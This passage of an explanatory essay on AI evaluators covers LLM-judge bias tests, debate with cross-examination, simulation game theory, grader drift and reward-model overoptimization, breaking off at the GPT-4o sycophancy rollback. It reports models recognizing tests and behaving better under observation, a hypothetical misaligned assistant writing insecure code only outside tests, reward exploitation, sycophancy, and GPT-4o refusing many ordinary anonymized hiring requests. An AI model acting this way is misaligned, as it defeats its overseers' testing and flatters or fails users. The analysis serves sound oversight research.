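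### Edits that change too much, and features that interact

The comparison depends on the quality of the edit. When Dev and colleagues used a language model to edit records of AI agents at work so that they broke a rule, people had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records. The model's safety restrictions caused most of the problems, so other edits may need less correction, and the simpler edits to answers needed none. But even a flawless edit can convey more than one thing. Karvonen and Marks compared candidates in alumni groups at two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, with candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The models favored the first group, but as the researchers acknowledge, a college's name also conveys prestige.

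They argue that race was at least part of the cause, because the gap shrank when they altered the models' internal signal for race, which they had located using different examples. An operator without access to the model's internals could edit the same feature in several ways, such as by changing names, pronouns or membership of a society. If all the edits move the verdict in the same direction, the change is less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

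Whether a feature matters can also depend on the setting. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in simple tests where the models were told to avoid it. After they added a description of Meta, its location and its culture, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the verdict removed the gap, and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Removing all mentions of diversity from the company description made little difference, so those mentions don't seem to be the main cause.

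Such results make it hard to generalize from a clean test to other conditions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description to compare candidates with. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so both studies may be right about their own conditions. Ten features with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, too many for an operator to run on every case. The best it can do is test with the same instructions, documents and selection rules it uses for real decisions, and test again when any of them change.

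### When a model recognizes a test

A judge that can distinguish tests from real cases might behave better during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six openly available models and found that the classifiers could partly tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

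Models that recognize a test do not necessarily behave differently. The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they were being tested had little effect on reasoning models' behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another experiment in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they seemed to be observed. Most of this research concerns dangerous requests rather than the grading of essays or applications, where a model has less obvious reason to behave differently.

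A paired test offers some protection against the judge recognizing that it is being tested, because the two versions look equally artificial. Recognition is therefore unlikely to create a gap between the results, but it could hide one if the judge ignored names only when it suspected a test. This might be why the simple résumé tests found no bias, although the bias that appeared when details about the company were added could equally have come from those details. An operator can reduce the problem by altering real applications from the current caseload and submitting them through the usual system, because an application with one changed name looks much like any other.

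### Removing a known influence

Finding that the order of answers influences a judge does not remove the influence, but a simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. If the judge chooses a different answer each time, the operator records a tie or sends the comparison to a person. Nobody needs to decide which cases to check. The procedure requires twice as many judgments, and a biased judge can leave comparisons undecided.

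The operator can also remove the influence of names by submitting every application under the same ten names and averaging the scores. Adding a second feature with ten versions would raise the number of runs per application from 10 to 100, and the method does not correct for features that the operator has not identified.

Hiding the name usually takes less work. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* that five models favored women in a Japanese hiring task. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the preference. However, the software that removed personal details clashed with GPT-4o's safety filter, and GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. Hiding the name also helps less if the applicant's college or writing style still indicates who they are.

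Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information inside the model instead. They compared its internal activity on examples that differed in race or gender and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. At each step of the calculation, they then replaced the model's activity v with

v − (v·u − m) u,

where v·u measures how far the activity lies along that direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups. This gives every candidate the same neutral value on that one scale and leaves the rest of the activity alone. The remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when only the college hinted at the candidate's race. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

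Retraining avoids extra runs and can correct a preference for features that an operator cannot hide, such as confident writing. However, a retrained judge may lose its preference for the answer shown first only in cases like its training examples, whereas averaging over both orders cancels that preference in every comparison. Retraining also replaces the judge that the operator has tested, so the operator would have to repeat the paired tests, including those that the old version passed.

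## Questioning a saved copy of an AI debater

Altering an input helps an operator who can tell good work from bad. It helps less when the work is too hard for the operator to judge, such as a large change a model has made to a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second model to find the faults. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and its result serves as the reward in training.

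The judge can know much less than the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes code and a second that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the first model defends the function line by line. The reviewer disputes one line, which relies on a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. The reviewer is an AI evaluator of the first model, and the human judge settles only the point on which the two disagree.

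### A claim with two meanings

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each round the debaters stated several claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

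The dishonest debater could exploit this format by making an ambiguous claim early and settling its meaning later. Suppose two models debate whether a factory complied with its permit in March. The permit requires every hourly dust reading to stay below 150. The daily averages did stay below 150, but several hourly readings did not. The debater defending the factory argues in two steps:

1. The factory's readings in March were below 150.
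2. If the factory's readings were below 150, it complied with its permit.

Step 1 is true if "readings" means daily averages and false if it means hourly readings, while step 2 is the reverse. The argument fails on either meaning, but the opponent can dispute only one step. If it disputes step 1, the debater says that "readings" meant daily averages and produces them. If it disputes step 2, the debater says that the word meant hourly readings. The opponent could point out the trick in an example this small, but that is much harder when the judge barely understands the subject and the argument contains dozens of ambiguous terms.

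### How cross-examination works

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the software saves a copy of that debater that has only the debate up to that point. The opponent can then ask the copy what the claim meant and quote the answers to the judge.

In the factory debate, the opponent asks the saved copy whether "readings" means daily averages or hourly readings. The copy has no information about which step the opponent will dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that suits that step. The opponent disputes step 2 if the copy answers "daily averages" and step 1 if it answers "hourly readings".

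The copy might answer at random to keep both meanings open, but the opponent can ask the same question ten times, starting from the same saved copy each time. If the two answers are equally likely, all ten will agree only about 0.2% of the time, and when they differ, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. If the copy answers "daily averages" 90% of the time, all ten will agree about 35% of the time. The opponent then disputes step 2, and the debater can answer the objection only by contradicting what its copy usually said.

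The opponent may question any claim, so training under this rule should reward debaters for making every claim precise, including those the opponent never questions. The 2020 experiments used human debaters, who cannot be copied, so Barnes and Christiano devised two substitutes for saved copies. In one, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and choose again, which required some good faith from the players. In the other, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim answered for the debater. This method depended on how well the debater's notes had prepared the teammate.

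### Separate witnesses and identical copies

Police question witnesses separately for much the same reason, but witnesses can agree on a story beforehand. A witness also learns from one interview what interests the police, and may tell the others or prepare a better answer for the next. A saved copy answers each question with no memory of earlier ones, even when the opponent repeats a question.

Copies have a different weakness as evidence because they share their mistakes, as repeated runs of one judge do. A hundred copies can therefore give the same false account without coordinating.

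Neither method, therefore, exposes a consistent falsehood. If the debater always says that it meant hourly readings and that all of them were below 150, cross-examination will not reveal that this is false. The opponent still needs the factory's records, but cross-examination provides a claim precise enough to compare with them.

### Arguments too long for either debater

Sometimes no record settles the matter, and the opponent has to find the flaw in a long argument by reasoning. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, debate with perfect play can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class where even writing down the justification for an answer could take exponentially long. But both results assume the debaters have unlimited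 computing power, so the honest one always finds the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano found that a debater could exploit an opponent's inability to find the false step in an argument. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to make progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The dishonest debater can then divide each range repeatedly, so that almost every claim is true and neither side can find the exception.

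Cross-examination does not solve the obfuscated-arguments problem, because the claims are already clear and a saved copy will give the same answers every time. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 50 of them finds it only 5% of the time. That one false step can ruin the whole argument, even though one error in 1,000 might be a fine record for an examiner's verdicts.

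Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat debate, because a judge might come to understand that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They worried more about their physics problems. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. Two honest arguments they laid out for comparison had about 30 claims each, and less than half of each argument was written down. To decide such debates correctly, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

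An expert can also know an answer is right without being able to break the reasons into steps a beginner can check. A physicist, for example, may trust an approach because it has worked on hundreds of similar problems. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check or that stay correct despite a few flaws.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

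Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on the second possibility. In their version of debate, one model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low.

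In the last round a person judges the chosen subclaim. Let p be the estimator's probability and let z be 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover's reward for the round is

a · (z − p),

where a is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it accepted it. The estimator receives the opposite amount. In earlier rounds the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims take the place of the person's answer, so the prover gains by predicting where the estimator will contradict itself.

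Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one at random and calls its probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. The estimator can still rate the prover's main claim as very unlikely, because it can tell that one of the subclaims is false. Under the older rules, the honest debater would have had to name the false subclaim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

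Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep its average reward low. For an honest prover to win as well, it must know the right answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε, for some reasonably small ρ.

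A review of medical studies can meet this condition. If two thirds of the studies favor a drug, overturning the majority takes serious flaws in a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. In a proof where every step is essential, ρ equals the number of steps, so a 1,000-step proof has a ρ of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks proofs.

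The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so most of its remaining errors are wrongful rejections. Such errors are the safer kind when a model requests permission to change a bank's software, but they harm an applicant whose case is sound but unstable.

The guarantee also covers only average rewards in training, so the verdict on any particular question could still be wrong. The proof allows the estimator eight times as much computing power for each additional subclaim per round, or about a billion times as much for ten. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and it builds one with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three later coauthors found and corrected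 the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with their protocol to future work. They cite earlier studies, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, that found some signs of more accurate verdicts on standard sets of questions. These results are encouraging for debate in general, but they don't show how much questioning a saved copy adds, or whether models trained to win would learn to build obfuscated arguments.

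### Running a copy before trusting the model

An operator can also use a copy of a model to find out what the model will do before relying on it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI system manage it. The company decides whether the system will cooperate or steal. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

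| | Company cooperates | Company defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the company earns more by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing. A credible threat of a penalty above $125,000 for stealing would fix this, because the company would then do better by cooperating.

Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a copy of the system and see what it will do. She trusts the company if the copy cooperates and walks out if it steals. She will not always pay, because if the company always cooperated she could save the money. Let s be the probability that she runs the copy, and suppose she otherwise trusts the company without checking. The company earns 25 by cooperating and (1 − s) · 150 by stealing. These are equal when s is 5/6.

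Let d be the probability that the company defects. Alice's expected payoffs are

- trusting blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d
- simulating: 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d.

They are equal when d = 0.07. In this equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the company cooperates 93% of the time. Alice earns $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. She still loses her savings in about 1.2% of cases, when she trusts blindly and the company defects. The old outcome is still possible, because a simulation isn't worth paying for if Alice expects the company to defect most of the time.

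Simulation replaces the $125,000 penalty here, but it still works through deterrence. The company gives up stealing because it might lose the deal, and the system itself doesn't need to fear anything. This also depends on Alice being free to walk out. A city that has already moved all its permit decisions to one company's AI evaluator would find it harder to threaten to leave.

Alice would earn even more, $18,000, if she could commit to simulating every time, because the company would then always cooperate. An operator could approximate this by requiring a test of every new version. *The Argument*, a web page on the limits of AI evaluation, describes a similar game in which securing cooperation takes a commitment of $100,000 with a credible threat of punishment, but only $100 with a test.

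### Cost and unpredictable choices

Lowering the price of simulation makes the company in Alice's game defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If simulation costs c thousand dollars, the company defects with probability c/100, while Alice simulates five times out of six whatever the price. At $1,000 the company defects 1% of the time. At $20,000 it defects 20% of the time and Alice earns nothing on average, so above that price she walks out.

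Making simulation easy can also do harm. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a business partner who protects her profits with a password. If the other partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money, so she refuses to start the business with him. A grant applicant might object if a competitor could privately test different wordings on the evaluator until one won approval.

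The calculation for Alice assumes that the copy shows exactly what the system will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if she learns only the probabilities. With the payoffs above, the company could then supply a system that steals 20% of the time. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, trusting this system brings her 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0 on average, no worse than walking out. The company would earn 50 instead of 25. But Alice can foresee this and has no reason to spend $7,000 on a simulation that gains her nothing, so she stops simulating and the game returns to the outcome in which she walks out.

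Cooperation can recover if Alice has a better alternative than walking out. In the 2024 paper's version, full trust earns her $20,000 if the system cooperates and loses her $100,000 if it steals, while a safer arrangement earns her $10,000 or loses her $25,000. She prefers full trust only if the system cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. At that rate, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, which is more than the $2,000 cost of simulation. The company accepts the higher rate because it earns less from the safer arrangement. Similarly, an organization buying an AI evaluator seems to be in a stronger position if it can give a new model a small share of its cases than if it must accept or reject the model outright.

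### A copy that can tell simulation from reality

All these results also assume that the copy behaves like the original. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on this assumption in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times, and starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant did this on a random 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, so a clean record would lower the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

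But a misaligned assistant that recognizes tests can write secure code in all of them and insecure code afterward. It is then as certain to pass as an aligned assistant, so a clean record doesn't help the company tell them apart, and the odds stay even. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. Kovařík and colleagues point out that such behavior doesn't require consciousness or desire.

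A misaligned assistant that can't tell tests from real use can get far less insecure code into use than one that can. Suppose it writes insecure code with the same probability q on every task, and a single insecure answer in 1,000 tests prevents its release. The expected number of insecure answers across 10,000 tasks in use is then 10,000 · q · (1 − q)^1000. This is less than four even at the q that maximizes it, about one in a thousand. An assistant that recognizes tests could produce 10,000. The tests therefore protect unchecked tasks for the same reason that random back-checks did in Gujarat, but only while the assistant doesn't know which tasks are tests.

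Hiding the test may not be enough to prevent this. *The Argument* points out that a model only has to recognize when a situation is real. Current dates, live data and project details can all reveal this, and the model needs them to do its work. Whoever builds the test must make every detail consistent, because the model needs to find only one mistake. *The Argument* presents this imbalance as a conjecture and acknowledges that some tasks should remain easy to test. Marking essays is probably one of them, since the judge sees little besides the essay and the instructions, and last year's essays look much like this year's.

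Cross-examination requires hiding less from the copy than simulation does. A saved debater can know that an opponent is questioning it, as long as it doesn't know which step the opponent will dispute. The operator can ensure this by saving the copy before the opponent chooses the step and by keeping hints out of the questions.

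## Freezing, replacing and recalibrating AI graders

When an operator freezes a model, the results of earlier tests remain useful, but any faults those tests missed also remain. A replacement may have fewer faults, but the operator has to find out what those faults are, much as a new audit partner has to learn about the client.

Essay grading is a good place to study this trade-off, because examiners have long measured how human graders differ. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied their methods to 12 AI judges and 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP, each scored by two trained raters. Every judge scored each essay at least three times, except one, which did not score the English essays.

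The study is a preprint by Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, and no journal had reviewed it when it appeared in August 2026. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, though the evidence for this comes from the author's own records.

### How far apart the judges were

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human scores on average, while the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. The gap between the two judges was 219 points, more than a fifth of the scale.

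Choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores, as is usual, would not have shown this. All 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation depends on whether two graders rate the same essays relatively high or low, so subtracting 100 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Such a shift does no harm if a school only ranks its students, but it matters a great deal if they need 600 points to pass.

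The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so it is uncertain how far each judge was from a sound human standard. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on that standard. On the English essays, which trained people scored, the two raters of each set differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the AI judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. Even after allowing for the wider span expected from eleven judges than from two people, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

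Nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard of consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. But their scores were still less accurate than a second trained rater's on most of the English sets. After three runs, the best judge's typical error was smaller than the difference between the two trained raters on only one of four sets (2.63 points against 2.74). On another set, its error was nearly twice that difference (3.54 points against 1.88).

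By Sunkavalli's figures, about 42% of the variance that judges added to the ENEM scores came from differences in their severity, 39% from their different opinions of particular essays and prompts, and only 19% from run noise, the part that averaging can remove. These percentages exclude any mistake that all 12 judges made about an essay, because the calculation counts it as part of the essay's quality.

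### The same essays under a new version

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. The table compares their scores on the ENEM essays. A negative shift means the newer model graded more severely. Small mismatches between columns come from rounding.

| Change of model | Shift in points | Distance from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
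| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101 to −56 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56 to −189 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127 to −147 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 to −23 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 to −40 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. They had no common direction, even within one provider's models, so an operator cannot predict the next shift from the last. The correlation with human scores never fell, but three of the five changes moved the judge's scores further from the human ones. An operator who upgraded because the newer model ranked essays slightly better could end up with worse scores. A newer model may not rank essays better either, since Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

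Suppose human graders would give a school's students an average of 600 points in two successive years. If the school uses Sonnet 4.5 in the first year and Sonnet 4.6 in the second, and its essays resemble those in the study, the average falls from 544 to 411. This looks like a decline of 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, although the students write as well as before. The school may blame a new textbook or a teacher. It could not detect the problem from either year's results alone, because the same judge scored everyone in each year.

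A measure of agreement with human scores that also counts the distance between scores changed clearly in four of the five pairs. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement, and that a school watching only agreement would therefore miss them. Watching this measure can reveal an update, but not whether the new scores are too high or too low.

### Calibrating against an anchor set

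Sunkavalli's remedy has five steps:

1. Pin the version. The operator selects a dated version of the model, instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a newer one, and keeps the instructions and settings the same.
2. Build an anchor set, a fixed set of essays that trained people have scored. The essays should come from the operator's own students and follow its own marking scheme.
3. Have the AI judge score the anchor essays, and average the difference between its scores and the human ones. This average is the offset.
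4. Subtract the offset from every score the judge gives.
5. Rescore the anchor essays on a schedule and after every change of version, and estimate the offset again if the scores have moved.

If the judge gives anchor essay i the score g_i and the human score is h_i, the offset from n essays is

offset = (1/n) · Σ (g_i − h_i).

Sunkavalli tested this on ENEM essays that were not used to estimate the offset. These tests were not preregistered, so they are more exploratory than the findings on severity.

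| Calibration | Typical error in points, averaged over the judges |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset from 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Offset from 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Offset from 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Offset and spread of scores, from 100 anchor essays | 154 |

The first ten essays bring most of the improvement, and simple statistics explain why. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors that remain once the offset is exactly right, an offset from n essays leaves a typical error of

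σ · √(1 + 1/n).

With σ just under 160, this gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 essays, which matches Sunkavalli's results. More anchor essays would therefore hardly help. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about individual essays, and some of it probably comes from mistakes in the human scores.

Calibration also changes who bears the errors. Measured against the human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. This is much better for students, but the judge still misplaced about a quarter of the essays, and Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make such decisions unassisted.

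Subtracting one number also assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad essays. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this gap would appear with any grader, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human grader overrated, so a second grader will usually give lower scores.

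The English essays helped separate this effect from a real one, because Sunkavalli could sort them by one rater's scores and measure the judges against the other's. The judges still overrated weak essays relative to strong ones in two sets, but not in a third, and the pattern reversed in the fourth. An operator should therefore compare the offsets for weak and strong anchor essays before applying the same correction to both.

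A new marking scheme can require recalibration even if the model stays the same. Rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the judges' order of severity, but rewording the English ones changed it considerably.

### Detecting a change of version

With the anchor set, the operator can detect a shift even without human scores. The operator subtracts the old version's score from the new version's score on each essay and tests whether the average difference is zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of 70 points, the standard error of their average is about 16 points with 20 essays and 7 points with 100. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Opus required about 100 essays.

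The operator needs the human scores to correct the shift. In the example with two versions of Sonnet, calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to almost nothing on average, but in any single case an error of up to about 13 points could remain. Marking more students does not reduce that error, because it affects the whole year's scores equally. A school whose average rises ten points after a version change therefore can't tell whether its students have improved.

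### Replacing a grader when nobody knows the right scores

Economists have recently run into the same problem with estimates of how many jobs AI will affect. Many of these estimates come from a language model that reads descriptions of each occupation's tasks and rates how exposed they are to AI. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), repeated the most common procedure with newer models, keeping the tasks and rating instructions the same.

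In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, four models (the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) estimated the average share of an occupation's tasks exposed to AI, and their answers ranged from 14% to 51%. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Unlike the essay judges, the models didn't rank the occupations similarly, so subtracting an offset would not have reconciled them.

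The choice of model also changed conclusions about employment. Yin and colleagues combined different sets of ratings with the same county-level employment data. They found a significant negative effect of exposure with one set and a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero with another. A researcher who updated the ratings with a new model could therefore report a change in the labor market that came entirely from the change of grader.

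Some disagreement is specific to this rating scheme. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different scheme, under which three models gave average task scores of 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. That scheme first screens out physical work, and the models may easily agree on which tasks are physical. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), seven models applied the older scheme's categories and put 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes where AI could help only with additional software, compared with 41% in the original ratings.

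An anchor set would be much harder to build here than for essays, because trained people would first have to agree on what "exposure" means. The researchers, quoted by Northwestern University, say it might mean that AI can do part of a task, that productivity will rise or that the job will disappear. A newer model may also give higher ratings because AI can now do more, so freezing GPT-4 as the grader would keep the scale constant but might leave the ratings out of date. The researchers' advice to publish results from several models is sensible until someone settles what the scores should measure.

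### When the user cannot freeze the model

Most organizations use AI judges over the internet and don't hold a copy of the model, so the provider can withdraw a version they depend on. This happened during Sunkavalli's study, when the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like the author's. The Portuguese scores were complete, but the judge could not score the English essays. A school in the same position would have had to change judges between two exams.

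Before a provider withdraws a model version, an operator can store that version's scores on the anchor essays, preferably from several runs, and later compare them with the successor's scores. Without those stored scores, the operator can still compare the successor with human scores but cannot directly measure the shift between the two versions.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can look healthy by its speed and availability while the provider changes the model's weights, numerical precision or hardware. They propose checking the model's behavior at intervals, as one would with an anchor set. The five shifts in Sunkavalli's study could include effects of this kind, because all the judges ran on one hosted platform and the comparison could not separate the model from the system that served it.

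The identifying information that providers return about a model is a poor substitute for such checks. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a hosted judge to rank ten candidates, and sent 100 such requests again, character for character, a day later. The judge gave the same ranking for 78 of them, although none of the information the researchers had recorded about the model had changed.

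These differences were ordinary run noise, not the overnight change Zhu and Zhang first took them for. When they repeated the requests five times a day on two days, two batches agreed on about 80% of the rankings, whether they came from the same day or different days. A second experiment over five days gave nearly the same result. The study is therefore no evidence that the provider had changed the model. Most of the changes were also small. Rankings counted as agreeing only if all ten places matched, and in the first replay the judge ordered 98.6% of the pairs within the rankings the same way as before.

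The experiment is still useful for detecting real changes. An operator who compares one ranking from Monday with one from Tuesday will often raise a false alarm unless the comparison allows for random variation between runs, as a paired test does. Some providers return a code for the system that produced each answer, but these codes don't solve the problem. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day's tests, and answers with the same code agreed no better than answers with different codes. DeepSeek's code stayed constant, but repeated rankings still matched only 88% of the time.

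Pinning a dated version fixes the weights, but the provider can still change the hardware and software that run them. An organization that runs an openly available model on its own machines has more control. Zhu and Zhang tried this with software meant to give the same result whatever the batch size. Rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89% when it handled eight other streams of requests. They tested one model on one system, so other systems may do better. Still, the result is a reason to test such software under a normal workload instead of relying on its description.

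For most graders, these small variations matter less than a shift of 133 points, and averaging reduces them. The main reason to hold a copy of the weights is that nobody else can then replace or withdraw the grader.

### A frozen grader as a training target

Freezing causes a further problem when the grader is a reward model, meaning that its scores are used as the reward for training another model. A school's AI judge scores essays by students who mostly don't know its quirks, but training keeps adjusting a model toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates confident writing, the trained model is likely to become more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

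Training that favors high-scoring answers also selects for the reward model's errors. Suppose a model's answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 8 points, the reward model's stable errors also have a standard deviation of 8, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The errors average zero across all answers. But if training favors the highest-scoring answer out of 100, that answer will score about 28 points above the average, and only about 14 of those points will reflect quality. The rest is stable error in the answer's favor, which reruns would not remove.

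In this example the answers still improve, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they can eventually get worse. The researchers needed a true score for every answer, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

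They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of difference between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When they simply picked the best-scoring of several answers, the gain in true score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by the formula the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

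R(d) = d · (α − β·log d),

which also rises and then falls. The small reward model's own score kept improving after the true score had begun to decline, so a developer who watched only the reward would have continued too long. Larger reward models and more training data allowed greater gains but did not remove the problem.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested using several reward models together, either taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement among them. This almost eliminated the decline from overoptimization when the ensemble was used to pick the best of several answers. It did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles helped, but the trained model still exploited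 errors that all the reward models shared.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines even with methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model.

Replacing the reward model during training may work better than freezing it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi alternated between training the language model and training a new reward model on preferences about its latest answers. The language model tended to exploit the reward model less with each round, though later rounds also brought smaller gains. A language model that had exploited an early reward model often failed to recover in later rounds unless the researchers restarted it from its original version.

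A developer may therefore want to replace a grader that a school would want to keep. But the developer also needs a fixed measure of progress, such as a set of human-scored cases that it never uses in training. Without one, a rise in reward after a replacement could come from better answers or from a more lenient grader.

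## Retraining and rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025

People who use ChatGPT can rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so any of them can act as an evaluator of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was so sycophantic (eager to agree with people and flatter them) that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

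### What changed in training

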